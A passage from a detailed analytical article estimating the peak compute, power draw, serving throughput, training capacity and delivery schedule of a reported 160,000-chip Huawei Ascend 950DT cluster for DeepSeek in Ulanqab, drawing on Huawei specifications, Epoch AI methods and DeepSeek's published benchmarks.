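Huawei has announced a total for a much larger system built from the same chip, which makes it possible to test the multiplication. Xu gave the speed of the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, with its 524,288 chips, as 524 exaFLOP/s in FP8. The chips would fill 8,192 compute cabinets, and the three sets of chip figures give these totals:

| | FP8, exaFLOP/s | FP4, exaFLOP/s |
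|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | 524 | 1,049 |
| Cabinets | 482 | 935 |
| Servers | 421 | 818 |
| Huawei's announcement | 524 | about 1,000 |

Only the roadmap figures reproduce the FP8 total. The cabinet figures fall 8% short and the server figures 20%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives the FP4 total as 1 zettaFLOP/s, which is too heavily rounded to show whether the roadmap or cabinet figures fit better.

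The match confirms that Huawei calculates a system's speed by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, with no deduction for communication. It doesn't show that the chips reach 1 petaFLOP/s, because Xu announced the chip and the SuperCluster in the same speech and the SuperCluster's figure is derived from the chip's. Huawei still used this method a year later. 财经网 reports 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8 for the next generation's SuperPoD of 4,096 chips, and 李 reports 2 petaFLOP/s per chip, which gives a total of 8.2 exaFLOP/s.

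The SuperCluster also depends on the 8,192-chip SuperPoD, which was not due until the fourth quarter of 2026 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). Building it from 1,024-chip machines would take 512 of them instead of 64, with the same peak total. Scaling Huawei's 524 exaFLOP/s down to 160,000 chips again gives 160 exaFLOP/s, while 2,500 of the cabinets on Huawei's product page would supply 13 exaFLOP/s less.

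## Calculating the power draw

If the chips sit in Huawei's cabinets, the cluster would need about 285 megawatts for its computing equipment and about 360 megawatts for the whole facility. Air-cooled servers would need more. Under reasonable assumptions about cooling, the facility total ranges from 340 to 460 megawatts. These estimates are based on ratings from Huawei's product pages, not measurements of working machines.

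### Cabinets and servers

Huawei lists the power usage of a 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet as about 100 kilowatts. For the 8-chip Atlas 650E server, Huawei gives a maximum input of 14.5 kilowatts. The power per chip is therefore:

Cabinet: 100 ÷ 64 = 1.56 kilowatts

Server: 14.5 ÷ 8 = 1.81 kilowatts

The cluster would fill 2,500 cabinets or 20,000 servers, so the machines that hold the chips would need:

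Cabinets: 2,500 × 100 kilowatts = 250 megawatts

Servers: 20,000 × 14.5 kilowatts = 290 megawatts

The figures of 1.56 kilowatts per chip for the cabinet and 1.81 for the server also cover ordinary processors, memory and storage. Both machines have one ordinary processor for every four AI chips, so the number of processors doesn't explain why the server needs 16% more power per chip. Fans probably explain part of the gap. The server has 30 fan modules, while liquid carries away much of the cabinet's heat, and the power used to cool that liquid mostly counts as facility power.

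The two ratings may also measure slightly different things. The server has six 3-kilowatt power supplies, one of them a spare, so the other five can deliver 15 kilowatts. Its 14.5-kilowatt rating is therefore clearly a maximum. The cabinet's rating is less clear, because Huawei's page calls it "power usage" in one place and a "100 kW power supply" in another. The second label suggests the capacity of the supply rather than typical consumption. The rating is also a round number, and if the true figure were 95 or 105 kilowatts, the 250 megawatts would become 238 or 263.

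The air-cooled server is less efficient than the cabinet. Its chips have 12.5% less FP8 compute and need more power, so it uses about a third more electricity per unit of peak compute.

### Networking and storage

The next step is to multiply by 1.14, the allowance for other computing equipment in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

Cabinets: 250 × 1.14 = 285 megawatts of IT power

Servers: 290 × 1.14 = 331 megawatts of IT power

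Epoch AI derived the factor partly from an Nvidia design, and it may be too low for Huawei's. Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 chips in one rack over copper cables. Huawei connects many cabinets with optical links and extra layers of switches, and Epoch AI notes that more switches, ports and optical modules increase power draw.

For this cluster, the 14% allowance comes to 35 megawatts. If all of it went to the 625 communications cabinets estimated earlier, each would get 56 kilowatts, with nothing left for storage or management computers. That might be plenty for a cabinet of switches, but Huawei's product page doesn't give the communications cabinets' power. If the right allowance were 25%, the cluster built from cabinets would need 313 megawatts of IT power, still less than the estimate for servers.

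### Cooling and electrical losses in Ulanqab

Facility power depends on the peak PUE. Epoch AI's two default values, 1.2 and 1.4, give a reasonable range for DeepSeek, and local evidence suggests the actual value is in the lower half.

In a June 2024 policy, *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见*, Inner Mongolia's government required new data centers to keep their PUE below 1.2. The policy covers the Horinger development zone, including a data center park in Ulanqab's Jining district, and directs large new projects to that zone. It should therefore apply to DeepSeek's site, but unless the government renews it, it will lapse in June 2027, about six months before the earliest reported opening. DeepSeek would probably have to settle the cooling design before June 2027.

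The national PUE limits are looser. Judge's briefing for the Uptime Institute, *China* (2025), gives a target of 1.25 or lower for new data centers in the national computing hubs and less than 1.3 for large new data centers elsewhere. One of the hubs is in Inner Mongolia.

Reported figures for data centers already in the city are similar. Huawei's own cloud data center there has an annual average PUE of no more than 1.2, according to 环球网's *华为云乌兰察布数据中心入选国家新型数据中心名单* (2022). It combines liquid cooling with indirect evaporative cooling, which uses the cold outside air without letting it into the server rooms. According to the same article, its power supply chain is 95.5% efficient. If DeepSeek matched that efficiency and had a PUE of 1.2, electrical losses would add about 13 megawatts to the 285, and cooling and everything else would add another 44. The state-owned power company China Datang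 also designed its Ulanqab data center for a PUE below 1.2, according to 环球网's report on the start of construction.

These figures come from the owners, and at least Huawei's is an annual average, so the peak is probably higher. China Daily's *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (2024) reports that data centers in Ulanqab can stay below 1.26 all year. It is unclear whether this applies to every day or only to the annual average, but 1.26 is a sensible middle value for the peak.

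| | Cabinets | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines holding the chips, megawatts | 250 | 290 |
| IT power, megawatts | 285 | 331 |
| Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, megawatts | 342 | 397 |
| Facility power at 1.26, megawatts | 359 | 417 |
| Facility power at 1.4, megawatts | 399 | 463 |

The upper end is still possible, especially if DeepSeek puts some of the chips in leased buildings. China's average PUE was 1.48 at the end of a three-year efficiency plan that began in 2021, according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025). An older building with that ratio would raise the totals to 422 megawatts for cabinets and 489 megawatts for servers.

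With cabinets, every 10,000 chips beyond the reported minimum would add 17.8 megawatts of IT power and 21 to 25 megawatts of facility power.

### Checking against Epoch's Horinger projection

Epoch AI has projected the power of another building full of 950DTs, at Huawei's Horinger site near Hohhot. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the building's opening in early 2028 raises the site's IT power from 216 to 351 megawatts, an increase of 135. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, and Epoch assumes that about 76% of the space will be in use. The exact number, 75,600 chips, appears in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Dividing one by the other gives:

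135,000 kilowatts ÷ 75,600 = 1.79 kilowatts per chip

At that rate, 160,000 chips would need 286 megawatts, almost exactly the cabinet estimate of 285. The agreement is weak support for that estimate, because Epoch probably started from the same Huawei specification. Multiplying the cabinet figure of 1.56 kilowatts per chip by 1.14 gives 1.78 kilowatts, so 75,600 chips would draw 134.7 megawatts, which rounds to Epoch's 135. The server figure would have given 156 megawatts. The match shows that the arithmetic follows Epoch's method, but if Huawei's figure of 100 kilowatts per cabinet is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same proportion.

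Satellite images could eventually provide an independent check. Epoch AI counts the cooling units around a data center, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the IT power from that. It expects the result to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a building with 285 megawatts of IT power, that range is about 200 to 400 megawatts, so the images could reveal a large error but not whether DeepSeek had chosen cabinets or servers. The estimate would also cover the whole building, which might contain other chips.

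More documents don't always settle how much power a site draws. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. The range for DeepSeek's planned cluster, 340 to 460 megawatts, is proportionally about as wide.

### The cluster's share of a gigawatt

The cluster would use between 29% and 46% of a one-gigawatt site's power. Much of that range comes from uncertainty over whether the reported gigawatt is IT power or facility power.

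Both meanings are in normal use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines a data center's "power capacity" as the power it can supply to its servers and other IT equipment, and its "grid interconnection capacity" as the maximum power requested from the grid, which includes cooling and a design margin. If Bloomberg's sources meant a grid connection, the margin would leave somewhat less than a gigawatt for the facility to use.

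| Meaning of "one gigawatt" | Share, cabinets | Share, servers | 950DTs in a full gigawatt, cabinets | 950DTs in a full gigawatt, servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 29% | 33% | 561,000 | 484,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 34% | 40% | 468,000 | 403,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | 40% | 46% | 401,000 | 346,000 |

The chip counts come from dividing one gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, by the power per chip. At the cabinet figure of 1.78 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt of IT power would run about 561,000 chips (1,000,000 ÷ 1.78). By the same method, Huawei's planned SuperCluster of 524,288 chips would need about 934 megawatts, so a gigawatt of IT power would be just enough for one.

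The one-gigawatt figure for the site is approximate. The Next Web describes the site as "roughly" that size, and TechNode refers only to gigawatt-scale power consumption. Even so, under every combination in the table, 160,000 chips would use less than half of the site's capacity, which is consistent with the report that they would be only part of it.

### Electricity over a year

All the figures so far are capacities, meaning the power DeepSeek would have to provide for. The average draw would be lower. Epoch AI points out that a chip's rated power is a maximum and that actual consumption varies with the workload.

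Smith and colleagues' model gives some idea of how much lower. In their main scenario, an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, and servers used for inference run at 20% of their computing capability on average in 2030. A high-energy scenario raises both numbers to 30%. For training they assume 80% utilization. If power rises in a straight line from idle to the full rating, the average draw as a share of rated power is:

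Idle share + (1 − idle share) × utilization

For the main inference scenario, this gives a load level of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The table multiplies the cabinets' 285 megawatts of IT power by this and other load levels, a PUE of 1.2, and the 8,760 hours in a year. The PUE is an annual average because the table calculates annual energy. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Average load, share of IT power | Basis | Average facility draw, megawatts | Energy per year, terawatt-hours |
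|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Inference, main scenario | 123 | 1.1 |
| 51% | Inference, high-energy scenario | 174 | 1.5 |
| 60% | Chinese policy goal | 205 | 1.8 |
| 84% | Training | 287 | 2.5 |
| 100% | Full load all year | 342 | 3.0 |

The 60% row is based on Judge's account of Chinese policy, which calls for layouts that use 60% of a data center's power capacity. With air-cooled servers, every result would be 16% higher.

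The lowest load in the table is probably too low for DeepSeek. The company has linked a price cut to the arrival of more Ascend machines, which suggests it is short of computing capacity and would keep new chips busy. During decode, a chip waiting for data from memory may use only a small share of its arithmetic capability while its HBM runs at full speed, so its power draw probably falls less than its utilization does. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 terawatt-hours a year seems more likely, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how heavily it loads its chips.

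The cluster would add noticeably to electricity demand even in Ulanqab. Internet data services in the city used 4 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. That is an average draw of about 920 megawatts. The cluster would use 0.75 to 1.25 terawatt-hours in half a year, or 19% to 31% of what those services used.

A year's electricity would cost only 1% or 2% as much as the chips. At the local price of 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour that Caixin Global reports, the annual bill would be roughly 450 to 900 million yuan. The chips alone might cost more than 40 billion yuan, according to the Chinese estimate from September.

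Caixin Global also says a one-gigawatt data center consumes 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, which is roughly its consumption at full load in every hour (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours). Scaling that figure to the cluster's power draw gives about 3 terawatt-hours a year, as shown in the last row of the table. Because this result assumes constant full load, it is not a forecast of what DeepSeek would use.

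### Wrong totals and their causes

A total near 160 megawatts probably covers only the chips. Huawei's product pages don't list the power of a single 950DT, but Epoch AI calculates that an Nvidia GB200 server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips. If the same ratio held for Huawei's cabinet, each chip would use about 1.02 kilowatts and all 160,000 would use 163 megawatts. That is less than half of the facility power, because it leaves out the cabinet's overhead, networking, cooling and losses, which together make up roughly three-fifths.

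The opposite mistake is to count an overhead twice. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53, 1.14 and 1.4, a combined factor of 2.44, to get facility power. But the cabinet's 100 kilowatts already includes the processors and memory that the 1.53 accounts for. Multiplying 250 megawatts by 2.44 gives 610 megawatts, when the correct result at that PUE is 399 megawatts (250 × 1.14 × 1.4).

Multiplying Epoch's figure of 1.79 kilowatts per chip at Horinger by 1.14 is a harder mistake to notice. The figure already includes that factor, but the result, 326 megawatts of IT power, looks believable because it is close to the 331 megawatts for air-cooled servers. Adding up all six of a server's power supplies also overstates the power. They total 18 kilowatts, which would raise the total for the cluster's servers from 290 megawatts to 360, but one of the six is a spare.

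Dividing a total power figure by 160,000 reveals most of these errors. The result should be about 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts per chip for IT power and 2.1 to 2.9 for facility power. Treating the site's full gigawatt as this cluster's draw gives 6.25 kilowatts per chip, four times Huawei's listed figure for a chip and its share of the cabinet.

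## Estimating how much work the cluster could do

The cluster could answer roughly 700,000 long requests per second running a model like DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, assuming 97% of each prompt has already been processed and cached. Without the cache, it could answer about 41,000 per second. Peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth limit how fast chips can do this work, and DeepSeek's December measurements indicate how close real chips come to those limits.

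### The upper limits on prefill and decode

DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many separate groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The weights that a model uses for one token are its active parameters. At two operations per active parameter, the limit on prefill is:

Prefill tokens per second = peak FLOP/s × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters)

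The limit on decode comes from the time the chip needs to read its memory:

Seconds per step = bytes read per step ÷ memory bandwidth

Decode tokens per second = simultaneous answers ÷ seconds per step

At each decode step, the chips read the shared weights plus each answer's stored context. A single token needs only the active weights, but the tokens in a large batch go to different experts, so the chips have to read almost the whole model. The decode formula for a large batch therefore uses total parameters, while the prefill formula uses active parameters.

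### A worked example with V4-Pro

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released as a preview in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Aesop Academy (2026). *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes its native weights as FP4 for the experts and FP8 for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. At FP4's half a byte per weight, the model takes up 800 gigabytes, plus a little more for the FP8 portion.

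This is slightly too big for one Atlas 650E server with 96-gigabyte chips, which has 768 gigabytes of HBM. With 144-gigabyte chips, the server would have 1,152 gigabytes, leaving about 350 gigabytes for context. With the 96-gigabyte chips, DeepSeek would have to spread each copy of the model over at least two linked servers or use a cabinet. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it needs about 142 gigabytes and fits on two chips.

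For prefill, V4-Pro needs 98 billion operations per token. With the cabinet's FP8 figure, the limits at 100% utilization are:

(0.919 × 10^15) ÷ (98 × 10^9) = about 9,400 tokens per second per chip

160,000 × 9,400 = about 1.5 billion tokens per second

At 30% utilization the cluster would reach 450 million. The FP8 rate applies if the chip multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs. If the inputs were also in FP4, the limit for the experts would nearly double. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with a long context, and that work lowers the real speed.

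For decode, suppose that each 64-chip cabinet runs one copy of the model, so each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes of weights. Suppose also that each answer has 0.5 gigabytes of stored context, and that the chip reads all of it at every step. With 32 answers per chip:

(12.5 + 32 × 0.5) ÷ 4,000 = 0.0071 seconds per step

32 ÷ 0.0071 = about 4,500 tokens per second per chip

| Answers per chip | Milliseconds per step | Tokens per second, each answer | Tokens per second, each chip |
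|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1 | 242 | 1,940 |
| 32 | 7.1 | 140 | 4,490 |
| 128 | 19.1 | 52 | 6,690 |

Increasing the number of answers a chip generates at once from 32 to 128 raises its output by only half, because at 128 it spends most of its time reading context. A 96-gigabyte chip runs out of memory at 167 answers, and a 144-gigabyte chip does at 263.

DeepSeek can exceed these decode figures by drafting, in which a small add-on to the model predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one step. A single reading of the weights can then yield several tokens. Shan and colleagues point out that drafting uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and that it stops helping when batches are large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

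### What DeepSeek measured

The figures DeepSeek published in December come from two hours of live V4.1 Flash traffic. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds. The cache supplied 97.2% of the input, according to 凤凰网科技. The rate can be this high when users or software agents resend the same long conversation with a little added at the end, because the system can reuse its earlier results.

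Each card's prefill speed was 26,030 tokens per second excluding cached tokens and 929,600 including them. The two figures are consistent, since 2.8% of the tokens were uncached and 26,030 ÷ 0.028 is about 929,600.

The measured throughput is a better basis for estimates than a utilization percentage derived from it, which isn't reliable. If V4.1 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, like V4-Flash, then the lower figure of 26,030 tokens per second requires 0.68 petaFLOP/s, or 74% of the cabinet's FP8 peak per chip. But DeepSeek's separate test charts go up to about 31,900 tokens per second, which would require 0.83 petaFLOP/s, more than the 0.804 listed for a chip in the air-cooled server. Either V4.1 Flash has fewer active parameters than V4-Flash, or it does part of the work in FP4, or the test machine had faster chips than the air-cooled server does.

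The charts also compare the 950DT with Nvidia's B200. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives approximate values read off the charts by eye. For decode, both systems spread the experts over 64 cards and used contexts of about 130,000 tokens. Both drafted three tokens per step, and 75% of the drafted tokens were accepted.

| Answers per card | 950DT, tokens per second per card | B200, tokens per second per card | 950DT as share of B200 |
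|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The B200 has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth and about five times its FP8 speed. At eight answers per card, neither advantage helps it much, so something else must be limiting both chips. The 950DT generates 332 tokens per second for each answer, at roughly three tokens per step, so a step takes about 9 milliseconds. Reading the weights of a model the size of V4-Flash, spread over 64 cards, would take only 0.6 milliseconds of that. Most of the rest is probably communication between cards, reading context and the fixed time needed to start many small operations. Good software can reduce these delays on either chip. At 256 answers per card, the B200 is 2.8 times as fast as the 950DT. That is between its advantages in bandwidth and FP8 speed, so both are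 probably starting to matter.

The gap is steadier in prefill, where the 950DT reached about 37% of the B200's throughput at every batch size on the charts. Its peak FP8 speed is only about 18% to 20% of the B200's, so it used about twice as large a share of its peak as the B200 did. 钛媒体 attributes this to DeepSeek's settings, which limit communication and waiting time but leave some of the B200's arithmetic capacity idle. The result therefore doesn't show that Huawei's chip is generally more efficient.

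*DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives similar ratios of 33% for prefill and 42% for decode against an unnamed competitor. A second item on the same site, *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), reports revenue of 117.9 yuan per card per hour on the 950DT and 318.1 on the comparison system, and wrongly presents the lower number as a cost advantage. Revenue per card measures how much output DeepSeek could sell from each card, so the 950DT earns 37% as much as the comparison card. It is the cheaper choice only if buying and running it costs less than 37% as much.

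### From one card to 160,000

To scale these results up, it helps to count the chip time that one request needs:

Chip-seconds per request = uncached input tokens ÷ 26,030 + output tokens ÷ 8,400

The table uses the decode rate for 64 answers per card. 钛媒体 infers that the live service runs near this level because it generates 138 tokens per second per answer, close to the 130 on the chart. DeepSeek doesn't give the length of its answers, so the table assumes 1,000 tokens per answer. It also assumes that DeepSeek divides the chips between prefill and decode in the right proportion and keeps them all busy.

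| Share of input in the cache | Chip-seconds per request | Requests per second, whole cluster | Total tokens per day, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.2% | 0.22 | 711,000 | 6,100 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 322,000 | 2,800 |
| None | 3.90 | 41,000 | 350 |

The cache changes the result by a factor of 17, far more than the choice between cabinet and server figures does. In the first row, about 96% of the tokens are cached input that the chips did not have to reprocess. A "tokens per day" figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tokens came from a cache.

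DeepSeek serves about 155 trillion tokens a day, according to 钛媒体, so the cluster in the first row could handle about 40 times its present traffic. This is surprising for a company that seems short of computing capacity. V4-Pro explains part of the gap, since it has almost four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash and would need correspondingly more chip time. DeepSeek also needs enough capacity for its busiest hours, and most of the cluster would not be running until late 2027 at the earliest. Even so, with 160,000 chips, DeepSeek seems to be preparing for much more traffic, much larger models or both.

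### Liang Wenfeng's four-to-one estimate

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in a private session, and a transcript leaked. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. At that ratio, the reported Ulanqab order of 160,000 chips would be equivalent to about 40,000 B-series chips.

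Cunningham checked the ratio against the GB300, a newer and faster Nvidia product than the B200, and found that it depends on the work:

| Measure | 950DTs per GB300 | The cluster in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | about 80,000 |
| Delivered inference | 2.9 to 3.3 | 48,000 to 55,000 |
| Delivered training | 8 to 10 | 16,000 to 20,000 |

The first row is based on published specifications, while the other two come from Cunningham's own model. Liang's four-to-one ratio looks slightly too high for inference. DeepSeek's charts also suggest this, since fewer than three 950DTs match a B200 even at 256 answers per card.

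Cunningham also estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, which is harder to accept. Shan and colleagues put the B200 at 2.17 kilowatts including cooling and other overheads, and the central estimate for this cluster is 2.24 kilowatts per chip. At 64 answers per card, the B200 generates 2.1 times as many tokens, so by these ratings the 950DT needs about 2.2 times as much energy per token. The GB300 should be at least as efficient as the B200. The 950DT could match the GB300 only if it drew far less power than its rating or served very few users at a time.

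### How the chips connect

Huawei links the chips in a SuperPoD with its own technology, UnifiedBus. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao describes this as Huawei's way of making up for weaker chips by joining more of them into one machine. Its earlier CloudMatrix 384 joined 384 Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged Huawei to be a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them.

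The 8,192-chip SuperPoD that Huawei announced would have 16 petabytes per second of link bandwidth, and Huawei's product page lists 1.72 petabytes per second for the 1,024-chip version. The link speed per chip is nearly the same in both, but a chip in the smaller machine can reach only an eighth as many others at that speed.

For serving users, 1,024 chips is more than enough. Spreading a mixture of experts over more cards leaves fewer experts on each, so each card reads less per step. But in every layer, each token then has to travel to the cards that hold its experts and back. Shan and colleagues calculate from DeepSeek's figures that a simple implementation would spend close to half its time on this traffic. According to DeepSeek's documentation, as quoted by 钛媒体, once memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck, spreading the experts further only adds communication. DeepSeek ran its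 decode tests on 64 cards. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, DeepSeek and Huawei built a 128-card supernode for the live service. The "UBL128" in the machine's name probably refers to this.

A single training run would gain much more from the larger SuperPoD. Suppose each SuperPoD trains its own copy of V4-Pro on different text, and all the copies combine their corrections to the weights after every step. At 2 bytes per weight, the corrections take up 3.2 terabytes. In a 1,024-chip SuperPoD, each chip handles 3.1 gigabytes of that. With the usual method, each chip sends about twice that amount, which takes 0.125 seconds at the 50 gigabytes per second that Huawei lists for the Atlas 650E's outside connection. In an 8,192-chip SuperPoD, it takes 0.016 seconds.

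A step on 60 million tokens would last about 0.4 seconds at 30% utilization. In the smaller SuperPoDs, the exchange would therefore take up almost a third of the step unless the chips could keep computing during it. Failures also disrupt training more than serving, because one broken machine can hold up thousands of others in training but takes out only one copy of the model in serving.

### The dispute over Huawei's software

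Critics of Huawei's hardware often object most strongly to its software. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) reported that developers often called CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Huawei was sending teams of engineers to major customers to keep their systems running. The article also says that large clusters of Huawei chips have historically had poor utilization, and that Huawei's own disclosed training runs used only several thousand chips.

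The same article gives a more favorable figure, but it is probably too high. DeepSeek had found that the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, which gives 593 teraFLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. But they also cite tests in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750 teraFLOP/s. If DeepSeek was comparing actual speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 teraFLOP/s, or 56% to 60% of its peak.

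Evidence of improvement has grown since then. When V4 came out in April 2026, Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software supported it properly on the first day. Only Nvidia's had done so for DeepSeek's previous major models. On 30 September DeepSeek announced that it had developed programming tools for Ascend chips with Huawei and was releasing them publicly (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026). Three weeks later, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) called Huawei's ecosystem mature and predicted that DeepSeek would rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

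Software can greatly change a cluster's output on the same hardware. Shan and colleagues found that better software alone raised the B200's throughput on V4-Pro by a factor of about 1.7 in six weeks. AMD's MI355X improved more than a hundredfold in 26 days, though it was barely usable at the start.

The critics' case now looks out of date for inference at DeepSeek, because the company is serving customers on the 950DT at useful speeds. It may still hold for other companies. Huawei's engineers helped DeepSeek, and Faisal notes that the published code leaves out the cache system, the separation of prefill from decode, and part of the load balancing. A company using that code would have to build those parts itself to match the live results.

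There is less evidence about training. Cunningham assumes 30% utilization, based on Huawei's reported result for training its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) relays a Shenzhen government statement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs handled post-training, the further training after a model's main run, and adjusted all of the model's weights. Huawei also says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilization by 1.5 times, but Cunningham notes that it gives no baseline for either. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reports a run on more than 50,000 domestic chips but has not disclosed its utilization.

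### A training run on the whole cluster

DeepSeek reportedly has no plans to train models on these chips, but the calculation is useful for judging the cluster's size. At 30% of the central FP8 figure, 90 days of training would give:

(147 × 10^18) × 0.30 × 90 × 86,400 = about 3.4 × 10^26 operations

The usual estimate for a training run is six operations per active parameter per token. A model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, trained on 35 trillion tokens, would need about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, so the cluster could in principle complete 33 such runs. The cluster's total also exceeds 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

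The true figure would probably be lower than 3.4 × 10^26. Huawei's 30% comes from earlier chips without FP8, and a chip is harder to keep busy when it computes faster. Applying the 30% to the cluster's BF16 peak instead gives 1.8 × 10^26. The calculation also assumes 90 days without interruption, whereas Cunningham assumes that only 40% to 75% of the time goes to useful progress. That would reduce the original figure to between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10^26.

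Cunningham's estimate for a smaller cluster supports the low end. In that estimate, 50,000 950DTs complete a run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations in about 49 days, which means they run at 12% of the cabinet's FP8 peak. At that rate, 160,000 chips would do 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Even this figure may be too high, because it assumes that a cluster more than three times as large would be just as efficient.

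Inference and training also overlap more than the reported plan implies. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model spends most of its time generating trial answers, which is inference, and only a small part of the work updates its weights. DeepSeek could generate those answers in Ulanqab on many independent copies of a model and do the updates elsewhere, without using the cluster as a single machine.

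## Checking when 160,000 chips could be delivered

Huawei will probably need until about the middle of 2028 to deliver 160,000 chips to DeepSeek. It could finish in the autumn of 2027 if its memory supply grows quickly and DeepSeek gets a large share of the chips. If supply stalls, it might not finish until late 2029. A cluster completed in 2028 should be compared with the data centers of 2028, not today's.

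### How many 950DTs Huawei can make

One of Bloomberg's sources expected a shortage of components such as high-end memory to limit 2026 output of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the September report. That could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Epoch AI's more precise median estimate is 320,000 chips, 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

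Memory is the limit because US export controls stop Huawei from buying current HBM from the three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch therefore estimates how much HBM Huawei can get and works out how many chips that would supply. For Chinese-made HBM, the main inputs are:

1. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch treats these as the rates CXMT reaches at the end of each year.
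2. A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026.
3. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as rivals such as Cambricon take more. XMC, a smaller producer, makes a tenth as much as CXMT, and Huawei gets all of it.
4. Each 950DT has 96 gigabytes of HBM, in four stacks of 24.

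The timing assumptions make the most difference. At 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026, CXMT would start 360,000 wafers. But if the rate was 5,000 a month in late 2025 and then rose in a straight line, the wafers that become chips in 2026 number only about 111,000:

5 months × 5,000 + 7 months × 12,300 = about 111,000

This is less than a third of 360,000. Epoch says its timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by a factor of four, so Epoch probably assumes a slower start. Huawei's share, including XMC's output, equals 85% of CXMT's, or about 94,000 wafers. Epoch's 240,000 chips then work out to about 2.5 per wafer, after losses in making and stacking the memory and packaging the chip.

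The estimate for smuggled memory is much weaker. Epoch starts from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It converts the extra revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumes that 80% reaches Huawei. That would supply 80,000 chips, which would contain about $115 million worth of HBM at that price. Epoch calls this estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

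Huawei also has foreign HBM left over from before the export controls, but it can't use this in the 950DT. Most of it comes in older 16-gigabyte stacks, which have too little capacity and bandwidth. Epoch assigns this memory to the older Ascend 910C.

The estimate of 320,000 could be too high or too low. If Huawei fitted 144 gigabytes per chip, the same memory would be enough for only about 213,000 chips. Memory might not be the tightest limit, either. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, has said China's advanced chip factories can't meet the demand for phone chips and AI chips at once. Epoch notes that if processor manufacturing or packaging runs short first, its figures for domestic output become upper bounds. Faster production growth at CXMT or more smuggling would raise the total.

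At 320,000 a year, DeepSeek's order equals six months of output, before Huawei serves anyone else. With Chinese-made memory alone, it equals eight months.

### The order as a share of total production

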